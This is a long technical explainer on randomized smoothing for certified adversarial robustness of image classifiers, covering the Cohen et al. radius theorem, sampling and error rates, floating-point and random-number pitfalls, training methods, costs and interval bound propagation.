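The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent for each input value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2, then

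g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with an ℓ2 norm below R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a standard Gaussian variable falls below 1.28 with probability 90%, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the vote has a certified radius of 0.64. The radius is zero when p is 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Raising σ increases the radius only if the base model still classifies the noisier copies correctly, so developers normally train that model on noisy pictures.

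A more general version also uses an upper limit q on the runner-up's probability and gives R = ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). It can certify a top class whose probability is below one half. With p = 0.45, q = 0.20 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.18.

### Why the worst base model is a half-space

Suppose class A wins with probability p at input x, and let δ be a fixed change to x. The theorem has to hold for every base model that produces this vote, so the proof uses the model whose vote for A falls most when the input changes from x to x + δ.

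1. The same noisy copy z can come from either input, but with different likelihoods. Its likelihood from x + δ, divided by its likelihood from x, is exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ²), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of δ. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.
2. The base model has to answer A on copies whose total probability from x is p. To leave A with as little probability as possible from x + δ, it should choose the copies with the lowest ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other choice leaves A with less.
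3. Those copies all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so they fill a half-space. The boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, because that distance gives A's side a probability of p.
4. Moving the input by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖. A's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 90% and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the vote, and a change of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. The half-space is a possible base model, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone in the two-class case. Most real networks lose less of the vote than a half-space whose boundary is at right angles to the attack, so their true radius is larger than the certified one.

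For a linear classifier, the certified radius R equals the exact distance m to the boundary. The cat picture at m = 0.5 keeps its label on Φ(0.5/0.25) = Φ(2) = 97.7% of noisy copies when σ = 0.25, so the theorem gives R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. When σ = 0.5, the share falls to Φ(1) = 84.1%, and R = 0.5 × 1 is again 0.5. In general, R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m. Smoothing also leaves the linear classifier's answers unchanged.

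The first certificates of this kind used a different argument. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed a method for protecting personal records. Differential privacy adds enough noise to a computation on a database that changing one record hardly affects the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. For privacy parameters a and b, and any change δ of the size the noise was designed for, every class satisfies

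average score at x ≤ eᵃ × (average score at x + δ) + b

The top class therefore cannot fall far and its rivals cannot rise far. The top class is sure to stay ahead if

its average score > e²ᵃ × (the runner-up's average score) + (1 + eᵃ) × b

This method produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but its condition is stricter than necessary. For a vote of 90% to 10% with σ = 0.5, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a radius of about 0.2 with the best choice of a and b, while the later theorem gives 0.64.

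### From votes to a radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so the software has to estimate it. The certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues handles one input as follows:

1. Run the base model on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes k for that class.
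3. Calculate a lower limit on p with the Clopper–Pearson method. The limit is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would occur with a probability of only α, the chosen error rate.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The algorithm needs two samples because the class that leads in one sample may lead partly by luck, so estimating p from the same votes would overstate it. If the wrong class leads in the small sample, it will almost always get less than half the votes in the large one, and the algorithm abstains. For simplicity, step 4 treats all the other votes as votes for a single rival. The algorithm therefore also abstains on the 45% to 20% vote, although the general theorem could certify it.

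Here are three results with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Votes for the top class | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 98.90% | 1.15 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |

In the first row, the base model made no mistakes, so only the sample size limits the radius. When every vote agrees, the lower limit is α raised to the power 1/n, so no input can get a radius above 1.91 with these settings. A million votes would raise that maximum to 2.17, a 14% increase for ten times the computation.

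In the second row, 1% of the votes go to other classes, and the radius drops by 40%. Almost none of that drop comes from sampling uncertainty, because the radius would still be only 1.16 if the developer knew that p was exactly 99%.

The third row has a larger radius than the second, even though it uses a hundredth as many votes. Its unanimous vote of 1,000 rules out a true share below 99.31%, whereas the second row's larger sample shows that the true share is about 99%. A developer who wants a larger radius should therefore look at the votes first, because more samples help an input like the third, while an input like the second needs a better base model.

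### Answering without a radius

An operator who needs only the smoothed model's answer can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure takes the votes for the two leading classes and computes the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. It returns the leading class if that probability is at most α and abstains otherwise. With 100 votes shared between two classes and α = 0.001, it returns an answer at 67 to 33 and abstains at 66 to 34. With 1,000 votes, a share of about 55% is enough.

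On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per picture, while certifying with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

The procedure returns a class other than the true winner of the vote with a probability of at most α, but it gives no radius. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the winner but can make the vote so close that the procedure abstains. In the earlier example of a class with 90% of the vote and a radius of 0.64, a change of length 0.6 can reduce the class's share to 53%, and with 100 copies the procedure will then almost always abstain.

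A developer can prevent this by certifying a margin. The formula in step 4 of the proof shows that this class keeps at least 60% of the vote for every change up to 0.51. A prediction from 1,000 copies would then almost always succeed. If an abstention is disruptive, for example because it stops a vehicle, the smaller radius is the one to specify.

### What the error rate means

The error rate α is the maximum chance, per run, that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate. With α = 0.001, a developer who certifies 500 inputs should expect up to 0.5 false certificates. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is up to 39%, and the results don't show which certificates are false.

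To have 99.9% confidence that all 500 certificates hold, the developer can divide α by 500. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.82 for 100,000 unanimous votes. Certifying the same input ten times and keeping the largest radius is much worse, because it raises the chance of a false certificate to as much as 1%.

Some methods that need less computation use the same symbol, α, for a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the large vote with a quick test, calibrated so that, on average, at most a share α of future inputs both pass the test and have an answer that the attacker has flipped. On ImageNet, with α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this reduced the certification step from 1,950 network runs to one. The test approved 56% of pictures at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. Because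 the guarantee holds only on average, an unusual group of inputs could have a much higher error rate.

### The certificate covers the vote

A certificate from randomised smoothing applies only to the smoothed model. The base model's answer to the original picture may change after an alteration far smaller than the certified radius. A developer who certifies a smoothed model but deploys the base model alone to save time therefore has no certificate for the deployed system. The same is true if the deployed system votes with a different σ or a retrained base model.

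As in the linear example, the certificate does not cover every change of the same length as the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, while the largest radius in the table is 1.91.

### Weaker ℓ∞ guarantees for larger inputs

Many specifications limit how much each input value can change, and for these the certificate gets weaker as the number of values grows. If all d values can change by up to r, the ℓ2 norm of the change can reach r√d. A Gaussian certificate with an ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

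For a CIFAR-10 image, the maximum radius of 1.91 covers an ℓ∞ change of 8.8/255, just above the usual limit of 8/255. With 99% of the vote, the radius is 1.15, which covers only 5.3/255 and falls short of that limit. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the maximum radius covers 1.25/255, less than a third of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

Other kinds of noise do not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studied noise drawn independently for each input value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. For a fixed σ and vote, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The proof uses a base model whose output depends only on the sum of the input values. Random noise mostly cancels in that sum, but an attacker can shift every value in the same direction, so a change of a few times σ/√d per value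 is enough to overturn most votes. With uniform noise, the radius shrinks even faster, like 1/d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to any noise distribution that works for every base model. Certifying robustness to perturbations of a fixed ℓ∞ size requires the noise variance to grow in proportion to the input dimension d for 99% of the pixels, until the noise overwhelms the image.

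Cohen and colleagues give the main reply to these limits, which is that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Suppose a 224 × 224 picture is an enlarged 56 × 56 one. Averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, which exactly offsets the larger √d. Real photographs gain some detail with resolution, so the extra noise they tolerate probably offsets only part of the loss. The limits also apply only to proofs that use the votes alone. A proof that uses the network's weights may do better, if the network is small enough to analyse.

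### Rotations and discrete data

The theorem also works for changes with a single parameter, such as the angle of a rotation. The smoothed model rotates the image by random Gaussian angles instead of adding noise to its pixels. If σ is 10 degrees and the winning class gets 99% of the vote, the certified radius is 10 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 23 degrees.

This is exact only if rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives the same result as rotating it by 15. On a computer the results differ slightly, because each rotation recalculates the pixels from their neighbours and cuts off corners. A valid certificate has to bound this difference.

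For discrete data, the noise can flip or replace entries at random, and the proof again ranks the noisy copies by their likelihood ratio. Suppose an input is a list of yes-or-no entries, the noise flips each with probability 20%, and the top class wins 90% of the vote. If an attacker flips one entry, the noisy copies in which that entry has its original value have a total probability of 80% before the attack and 20% after it. The remaining copies have 20% before and 80% after. The worst base model gives the top class all of the first group and half of the second, which makes 80% + 10% before the attack and 20% + 40% after it. The class therefore keeps at least 60% of the vote, which is more than half, so the certificate covers any single flip.

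If an attacker can only insert words, the certificate has to cover deletions, because the operator receives the text after the insertion and deleting the inserted words recovers the original. Zargarbashi and colleagues distinguish the changes an attacker can make from the reverse changes a certificate must cover.

### Votes that leave copies out

Some systems discard noisy copies that are impossible or on which the base model is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten copies, and the base model assigns 90% of the rest to one class. That class has only 9% of all the copies, and the theorem applies to the 9%. Putting 90% into the formula ignores that a change to the input also changes which copies are kept.

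Their simplest counterexample has one input value and σ = 1. The system discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, labels those below −1 as 0, and labels those above 1 as 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the votes from the remaining copies, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

Dividing by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, fixes the problem. Label 0 then has 18.4% and label 1 has 13.6%. The general formula gives ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, the exact distance. The correction needs no additional network runs and doesn't change the system's answers.

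The ordinary calculation is still safe if the kept copies form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This holds, for example, when the filter keeps only pictures whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 255. It usually doesn't hold for filters based on a network's confidence. For one publicly released filter of this kind, Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the radii that the ordinary calculation gave. They also prove that the shares among surviving votes cannot support any positive radius without further information about the filter.

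### When rounding breaks the proof

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round to a limited number of digits. When software adds noise to a pixel, the original pixel value therefore affects which rounded results can occur, and a base model can detect this effect.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, gave an example of an incorrect certificate using one line of code. The base model takes a value z, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals z exactly. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. In floating-point arithmetic, with noise of σ = 0.5, it returned 1 on practically all noisy copies of the input 210/255, but on only 46% of noisy copies of the input 0. The standard algorithm certifies a radius of about 1.9 around 210/255, although the vote changes at 0, which is 0.82 away.

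The theorem works because two nearby pictures produce largely the same noisy copies. Rounding can reduce this overlap, and the effect grows with the number of pixels. For two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by at most 2/255 per value, Voráček and Hein estimate that rounding can reduce the chance that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other to about 2 in 10 million. They used this to construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on all of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, regrouped into two classes. Each of those pictures has an adversarial example within a distance of 1, so the certificates are false.

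A developer is unlikely to produce such a model by accident. On the ordinary networks they tested, Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between standard certificates and ones that account for rounding. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2% with standard certificates and 60.0% with rounding accounted for. The danger is that a supplier who knows the test images could build one deliberately to fake the result. Voráček and Hein compare this to car makers who cheated by detecting emissions tests.

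Their repair rounds every noisy copy to whole brightness steps and treats this rounding as part of the base model. The software draws the rounded values directly, using random whole numbers and probabilities calculated to high precision, so it never adds noise to a pixel in rounded arithmetic. In the one-line example, the repair reduces the radius to 0.6, which is correct.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if the software draws the noise once and reuses it for every picture, and 31.7 seconds if it draws fresh noise each time. With reuse, the expected number of false certificates is still at most 0.5 in 500, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise samples can give many pictures false certificates at once.

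Rounding can also make the computed radius too large or the measured length of an attack too short. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for attacks just inside certified radii. Against randomised smoothing on handwritten digits, with α = 0.1%, they succeeded up to 21.11% of the time. They measured the length of each attack in ordinary rounded arithmetic, so some of these attacks may lie just outside the radius. On random linear classifiers, the success rate fell from about 50% to about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead.

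Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a reliable fix, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that they could still fool after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. They propose using interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit through every calculation, and reporting the lower limit as the radius. This stopped all their attacks on random linear classifiers. For smoothing, it would protect the radius calculation but not the sampling, which needs the other repair.

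### Weak random numbers

The certificate also depends on the noise being Gaussian. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with the default random number generator of the Python library NumPy. One attack turned some negative noise values positive, and another pulled some values towards zero. Both attacks change the noisy inputs on which the base model votes, so the software reports the wrong radius.

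Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with σ = 0.25. The crudest form of tampering, which made all the noise positive, inflated one radius 81-fold. The two forms hardest to detect inflated radii by up to 18 and 6 times, and raised the radius by more than half on 9% and 7%, respectively, of the pictures whose label stayed the same. When a radius is inflated that much, attacks can succeed inside it. They cite attacks by Cohen and colleagues on smoothed ImageNet models that succeeded on 17% of pictures at 1.5 times the correct certified radius, and on 53% at twice the radius. Tampering can also shrink the radius, which makes the operator waste computation or abstain.

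Standard checks can miss the tampering. NIST's test suite for random number generators detected every tampered version, but it detected the two subtlest only in sequences of more than 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for the three tests that detected those two is 100 bits. The suite also examines the raw bits, while smoothing depends on the Gaussian values that the software makes from them. One tampered generator passed a common test for Gaussian data, run on 5,000 values, at NIST's usual threshold.

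Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several different tests on about 100,000 values of the Gaussian noise itself, since no single test reliably caught every attack. Even a sound generator sometimes fails a test, so a developer also needs to inspect the generator's design and code. NIST's suite takes hours to run, so it can't be used as a continuous check during operation. A supplier can instead run the full tests before release, record the exact versions of the generator and the library, and repeat the tests whenever either changes.

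## Preparing a model for smoothing, and what it costs

The smoothing theorem applies to any base model, but it certifies very little for an ordinary network. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed networks trained without noise, using σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the vote was right for 8.4% of pictures, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes, and only 0.8% had a certified radius of at least 0.5. For networks trained on noisy pictures, these figures were 63.4% and 41.4%. On ImageNet, training with noise raised the share classified correctly from 0.4% to 56.5%. Smoothing therefore usually needs noise in both training and inference.

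### Training with the same noise

Cohen and colleagues give a geometric explanation for the failure. Adding Gaussian noise to a picture with thousands of values almost always moves it far from the original. Clean and noisy pictures therefore form practically separate sets, and there is no reason to expect a network trained only on clean pictures to do well on noisy ones.

Their remedy is data augmentation with Gaussian noise, at the σ that the smoothed model will use.

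The average training loss over noisy copies of a picture gives a lower bound on the picture's certified radius. When the network misclassifies a copy, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the usual loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is at least 0.69. If the loss averages 0.069 over the copies, at most 10% of them can be misclassified. The correct class then gets at least 90% of the vote, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is at least 0.64.

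The noise level used in training should match the one used for smoothing. A network trained at σ = 0.25 would receive noise twice as large at σ = 0.5, so each noise level normally needs its own network.

### Other ways to strengthen the vote

Adversarial training can also target the smoothed model, using an attack that Salman and colleagues designed in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). The attack averages the network's outputs over several noisy copies of a picture and searches for the change to the picture that most lowers the correct class's average. The network then trains on noisy copies of the changed picture. The resulting models clearly beat all earlier classifiers with ℓ2 proofs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A weak attack does less damage here than in plain adversarial training. It may leave the radii small, but it can't make a certificate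 false, because the software measures the vote after training.

With four noisy copies of each training image and ten attack steps, adversarial training takes 92 forward-pass equivalents per image (80 for the attack and 12 for the final update), compared with 3 for ordinary training.

A consistency penalty is cheaper. It adds this term to the loss:

penalty = λ × average divergence between the mean prediction and each noisy prediction + η × entropy of the mean prediction

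Suppose two noisy copies of a cat picture get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for "cat". The first part of the penalty pushes the two predictions together, and the second pushes their mean of 0.7 towards certainty. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) chose this penalty for part of their system because it is the fastest of the competitive training methods. In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) propose a related penalty on similarity between the weight vectors in a layer, which limits how much the layer can amplify a change in its input.

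Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy, and an unchanged classifier labels the result. Carlini and colleagues introduced the version with a diffusion model in 2022, using a single denoising step. Its components resemble those of DiffPure, but this method takes a vote over many copies with a fixed σ. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as the base model, so the certificate holds however badly the denoiser works. One classifier can also serve every noise level. However, the denoiser has to run on every copy, and the ImageNet denoiser that Sun and colleagues used has 552 million weights, compared with 305 million in the classifier.

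### Certified accuracy by radius

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models with noise and reported certified accuracies on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Each figure is for the best σ at that radius, so no single model achieved all four. The model that reached 12% at radius 3.0 had a clean accuracy of only 44%.

All results in the next table use σ = 0.5. The denoiser results come from Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The other results come from Lin and colleagues, who used 100,000.

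| Preparation | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Noise training | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| Noise training with a regulariser (ADRE, 2020) | 65.2% | 46.7% | 28.1% | 60.1% | 49.9% | 38.8% |
| Ensemble of noise-trained networks (2022) | 68.8% | 48.4% | 29.5% | 61.2% | 50.1% | 39.6% |
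| Diffusion denoiser, unchanged classifier | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Noise training with uneven noise (UCAN, 2025) | 83.3% | 78.4% | 74.0% | 65.3% | 58.9% | 50.1% |

The denoiser is the strongest choice on ImageNet, although part of its lead probably comes from a larger classifier with more pretraining. The result also depends on the implementation. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues paired a diffusion denoiser with the same type of classifier and measured 51.6% at radius 0.5, nearly 13 points lower.

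UCAN's CIFAR-10 result is hard to compare with the others in the table. UCAN adds different amounts of noise to different input values, which stretches the certified region in some directions and shrinks it in others, so a single radius may not describe the same set of changes as it does for the other methods. At radius 1.0, UCAN's figure is more than twice that of any other method. A buyer should ask how the supplier calculated the radius before relying on such a figure.

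### Choosing σ

For a certified radius of 0.5, the share of the vote that a picture needs falls from 97.7% at σ = 0.25 to 69.1% at σ = 1.0, but the extra noise also makes the picture harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues measured the combined effect on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion denoiser:

| σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
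| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 3.20 |

The last column gives the limit set by a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies, which explains the zeros.

The choice of σ should therefore start from the radius in the specification. A developer can rule out every σ that cannot certify that radius, then compare the others on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, this gives σ = 0.25 for a radius of 0.5 and σ = 0.5 for a radius of 1.0. Setting σ to 1.0 as a precaution would lower accuracy on unaltered pictures by 25 to 39 points, and it helps only for radii above about 1.5.

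### Letting σ vary by input

The σ that gives the largest radius differs from picture to picture, because some pictures stay recognisable under heavier noise than others. Trying several values on each input and keeping the best result breaks the proof, because the theorem compares votes taken with the same σ at the original and the altered input, and an attacker's change may alter which σ is chosen.

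For example, suppose the base model takes one number as input and answers B between 0.9 and 1.1, and A everywhere else. The system uses σ = 1 for inputs below 0.9 and σ = 0.05 for the rest. At input 0, A wins 95.2% of the vote, and the usual formula gives a radius of 1.66. At input 1, the system switches to σ = 0.05 and B wins 95.4% of the vote, so the answer changes at a distance of 1, well inside the supposed radius.

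Sun and colleagues prove that if σ is constant within a distance R₁ of the input, and ordinary smoothing with that σ gives a radius of R₂, then the answer cannot change within the smaller of the two distances. In the example R₁ is 0.9, so the certified radius drops from 1.66 to 0.9, which is correct. They also checked their proofs by computer, using the proof language Lean.

Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing regions of inputs during operation, which made an answer depend on the inputs that came before it. Dual randomised smoothing needs no such memory. It uses two smoothed models:

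1. A first network looks at noisy copies of the input and votes on which σ to use, for example 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Its own noise level is fixed, so the standard theorem gives R₁.
2. The classifier votes on the label, with the chosen σ. This gives R₂.
3. The system returns the label and the smaller radius. Each stage gets half of the permitted error rate α.

To train the first network, the developer estimates the radius of every training picture at each σ from only 100 noisy copies. The target for each σ is proportional to exp(radius). If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the targets are 14%, 71% and 14%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are nearly equal, since choosing the wrong σ would reduce the radius by only 0.1.

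Dual smoothing took 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing. It certified more images at most radii than Multiscale, the best earlier method with variable σ. At radius 0.5, it certified 45.3% of images, compared with 39.2% for Multiscale.

At every ImageNet radius that Sun and colleagues report, one of their two fixed-σ models had higher certified accuracy than the fine-tuned dual model, for example 64.4% against 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 24.0% against 17.0% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 the dual model led only at large radii, with 8.8% against 7.3% at 1.75. If a specification sets only one radius, a fixed σ is simpler and usually better. The dual model suits a product that needs high clean accuracy and some certified accuracy at large radii. On ImageNet it combines 74.0% at radius 0 with 17.0% at 2.0, whereas σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at 2.0 and σ = 1.0 gets only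 56.0% at radius 0.

### One training bill or a bill for every input

Adversarial training costs extra once, while smoothing costs extra for every input. Take 50,000 training pictures, 200 passes through them and ten attack steps per picture, which makes 10⁸ attack steps. At three forward passes per step, the attack adds 3 × 10⁸ forward passes in total, or 2 × 10⁸ if the software skips the gradients for the weights. A smoothed network of the same size reaches that total as follows:

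| Work per input | Network runs per input | Inputs until the costs are equal | Time at ten inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| Certificate, 10,000 copies | 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 minutes |
| Prediction, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 300,000 | 8.3 hours |
| Prediction, 100 copies | 100 | 3 million | 3.5 days |

For almost any system in continuous use, smoothing is more expensive than adversarial training. But it provides proofs of robustness, which adversarial training can't, so the comparison matters mainly to a buyer who could accept a tested model without them.

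Certifying a test set also takes a lot of computation. With 100,000 copies of each of 10,000 pictures, it takes 10⁹ network runs, more than three times the computation of the attack. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on one graphics card, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. For ImageNet they certified only 500 pictures. An operator who is satisfied with a certified accuracy measured before release can afterwards use the prediction procedure, which takes less computation.

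### Faster certification

The safest way to reduce computation is to stop sampling early. The usual confidence limit is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so software that stops as soon as the result looks good can issue false certificates. A confidence sequence is a set of limits that holds at all sample sizes at once, so it remains valid when sampling stops early. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 method by Voráček that uses confidence sequences cut the time per picture from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. With noise-trained networks, certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary smoothing at every radius.

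Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, replaces the noisy copies with a calculation:

1. Run the network once on the unaltered picture, and calculate how its internal features respond to small changes in the input.
2. Treat the network as linear around that picture. Gaussian noise in the input then produces approximately Gaussian noise in the class scores. The method also adds some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
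3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from it, which takes little time, count how often each class comes first, and put the lower confidence limit into the usual radius formula.

This reduced certification time to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, the time for one network fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speedup. The reported certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise is 85.4% at radius 0 and 81.1% at radius 0.5.

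Those accuracy figures should not count as certificates. Direct sampling of a network without noise training was right on 8.4% of pictures at the same σ, so the calculation does not describe the real vote. The linear step is probably the cause. It centres the noisy scores on the clean picture's scores and assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 27.7. The paper's error bound covers the Dirichlet step when the scores vary little, but it does not cover the linear step. The confidence limit in step 4 covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution. Noise training slightly lowered the method's certified accuracy, although it greatly improves the real vote. The method might still serve as a quick screen if a developer first compares its vote shares with sampled ones on a few hundred pictures.

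The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues save computation by limiting only the average rate of false approvals. The developer first takes 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures like those the system will meet and runs the full certification on each. The developer then adds noise to each picture once, records the network's score for the predicted class, and finds the lowest score threshold at which few pictures pass without a full certificate. In operation, each picture takes 51 network runs instead of 2,000, because 50 noisy copies determine the label and one more has to score above the threshold.

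The limit on "few" has to allow for an attacker who pushes the score up. For a permitted false-approval rate α and a radius r, it is

limit = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.6% for a radius of 0.25 and 0.41% for 0.5. A smaller limit requires more calibration pictures, at least 62 for a radius of 0.25, 244 for 0.5 and about 7,500 for 1.0. It also makes the threshold stricter. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the proxy approved 29.0% of pictures at radius 0.5, while ordinary smoothing certified 54.7%.

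An operator can run the full certification whenever the proxy rejects an input. This recovers the lost approvals, but it raises the average number of runs to 829 at radius 0.14 and 1,512 at 0.5. The approvals still have only the average guarantee, which assumes that attackers don't choose which clean pictures enter the system. That guarantee may be acceptable for auditing a large dataset, but it is a poor fit for a login system, where an attacker can pick the photograph most likely to be wrongly approved.

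### Uneven effects across classes

Zargarbashi and colleagues' proxy performs very unevenly across classes. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.25, it approved 54.7% of automobile pictures but only 7.9% of cat pictures. Of the approved cat pictures, 10.4% had no full certificate, compared with 3.1% of the approved horse pictures. A separate threshold for each class would help, but each threshold needs its own calibration pictures. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would need at least 62,000 calibration pictures at this radius.

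Ordinary smoothing can also favour some classes. In the example with one input value, class B occupies a narrow interval. With a fixed σ of 1, B gets at most 8% of the vote at any input, so the smoothed model never predicts B. If few inputs belong to B, overall accuracy barely falls. A developer comparing noise levels should therefore look at clean and certified accuracy for each class, and check whether a higher σ has reduced any class's accuracy to zero.

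## Proving robustness without random sampling

Randomised smoothing uses only a network's answers, so it has to sample thousands of them. A developer who has the weights can instead pass the whole set of perturbed inputs through the layers, calculate which scores the network can produce, and check that the correct class always scores highest. The resulting proof doesn't depend on chance, and it applies to the ordinary network, so predictions don't require a vote. But the calculation gets hard for large networks, and the networks it suits best are less accurate on unaltered inputs.

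### Interval bounds by hand

Many networks alternate weighted sums with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A tiny network of this kind has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

cat = 2.5 + h₂ and dog = h₁ + 2h₂

For the input (0, 0), "cat" scores 2.5 and "dog" scores 0. Suppose the perturbation set lets each input value change by at most 1. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time:

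| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| z₁ and z₂ | −2 | 2 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| cat | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| dog | 0 | 6 |

In the worst case these limits allow, "cat" scores 2.5 and "dog" scores 6, a margin of −3.5, so the proof fails. But the network is robust, because the margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2 within the set. "Cat" therefore always leads by at least 0.5.

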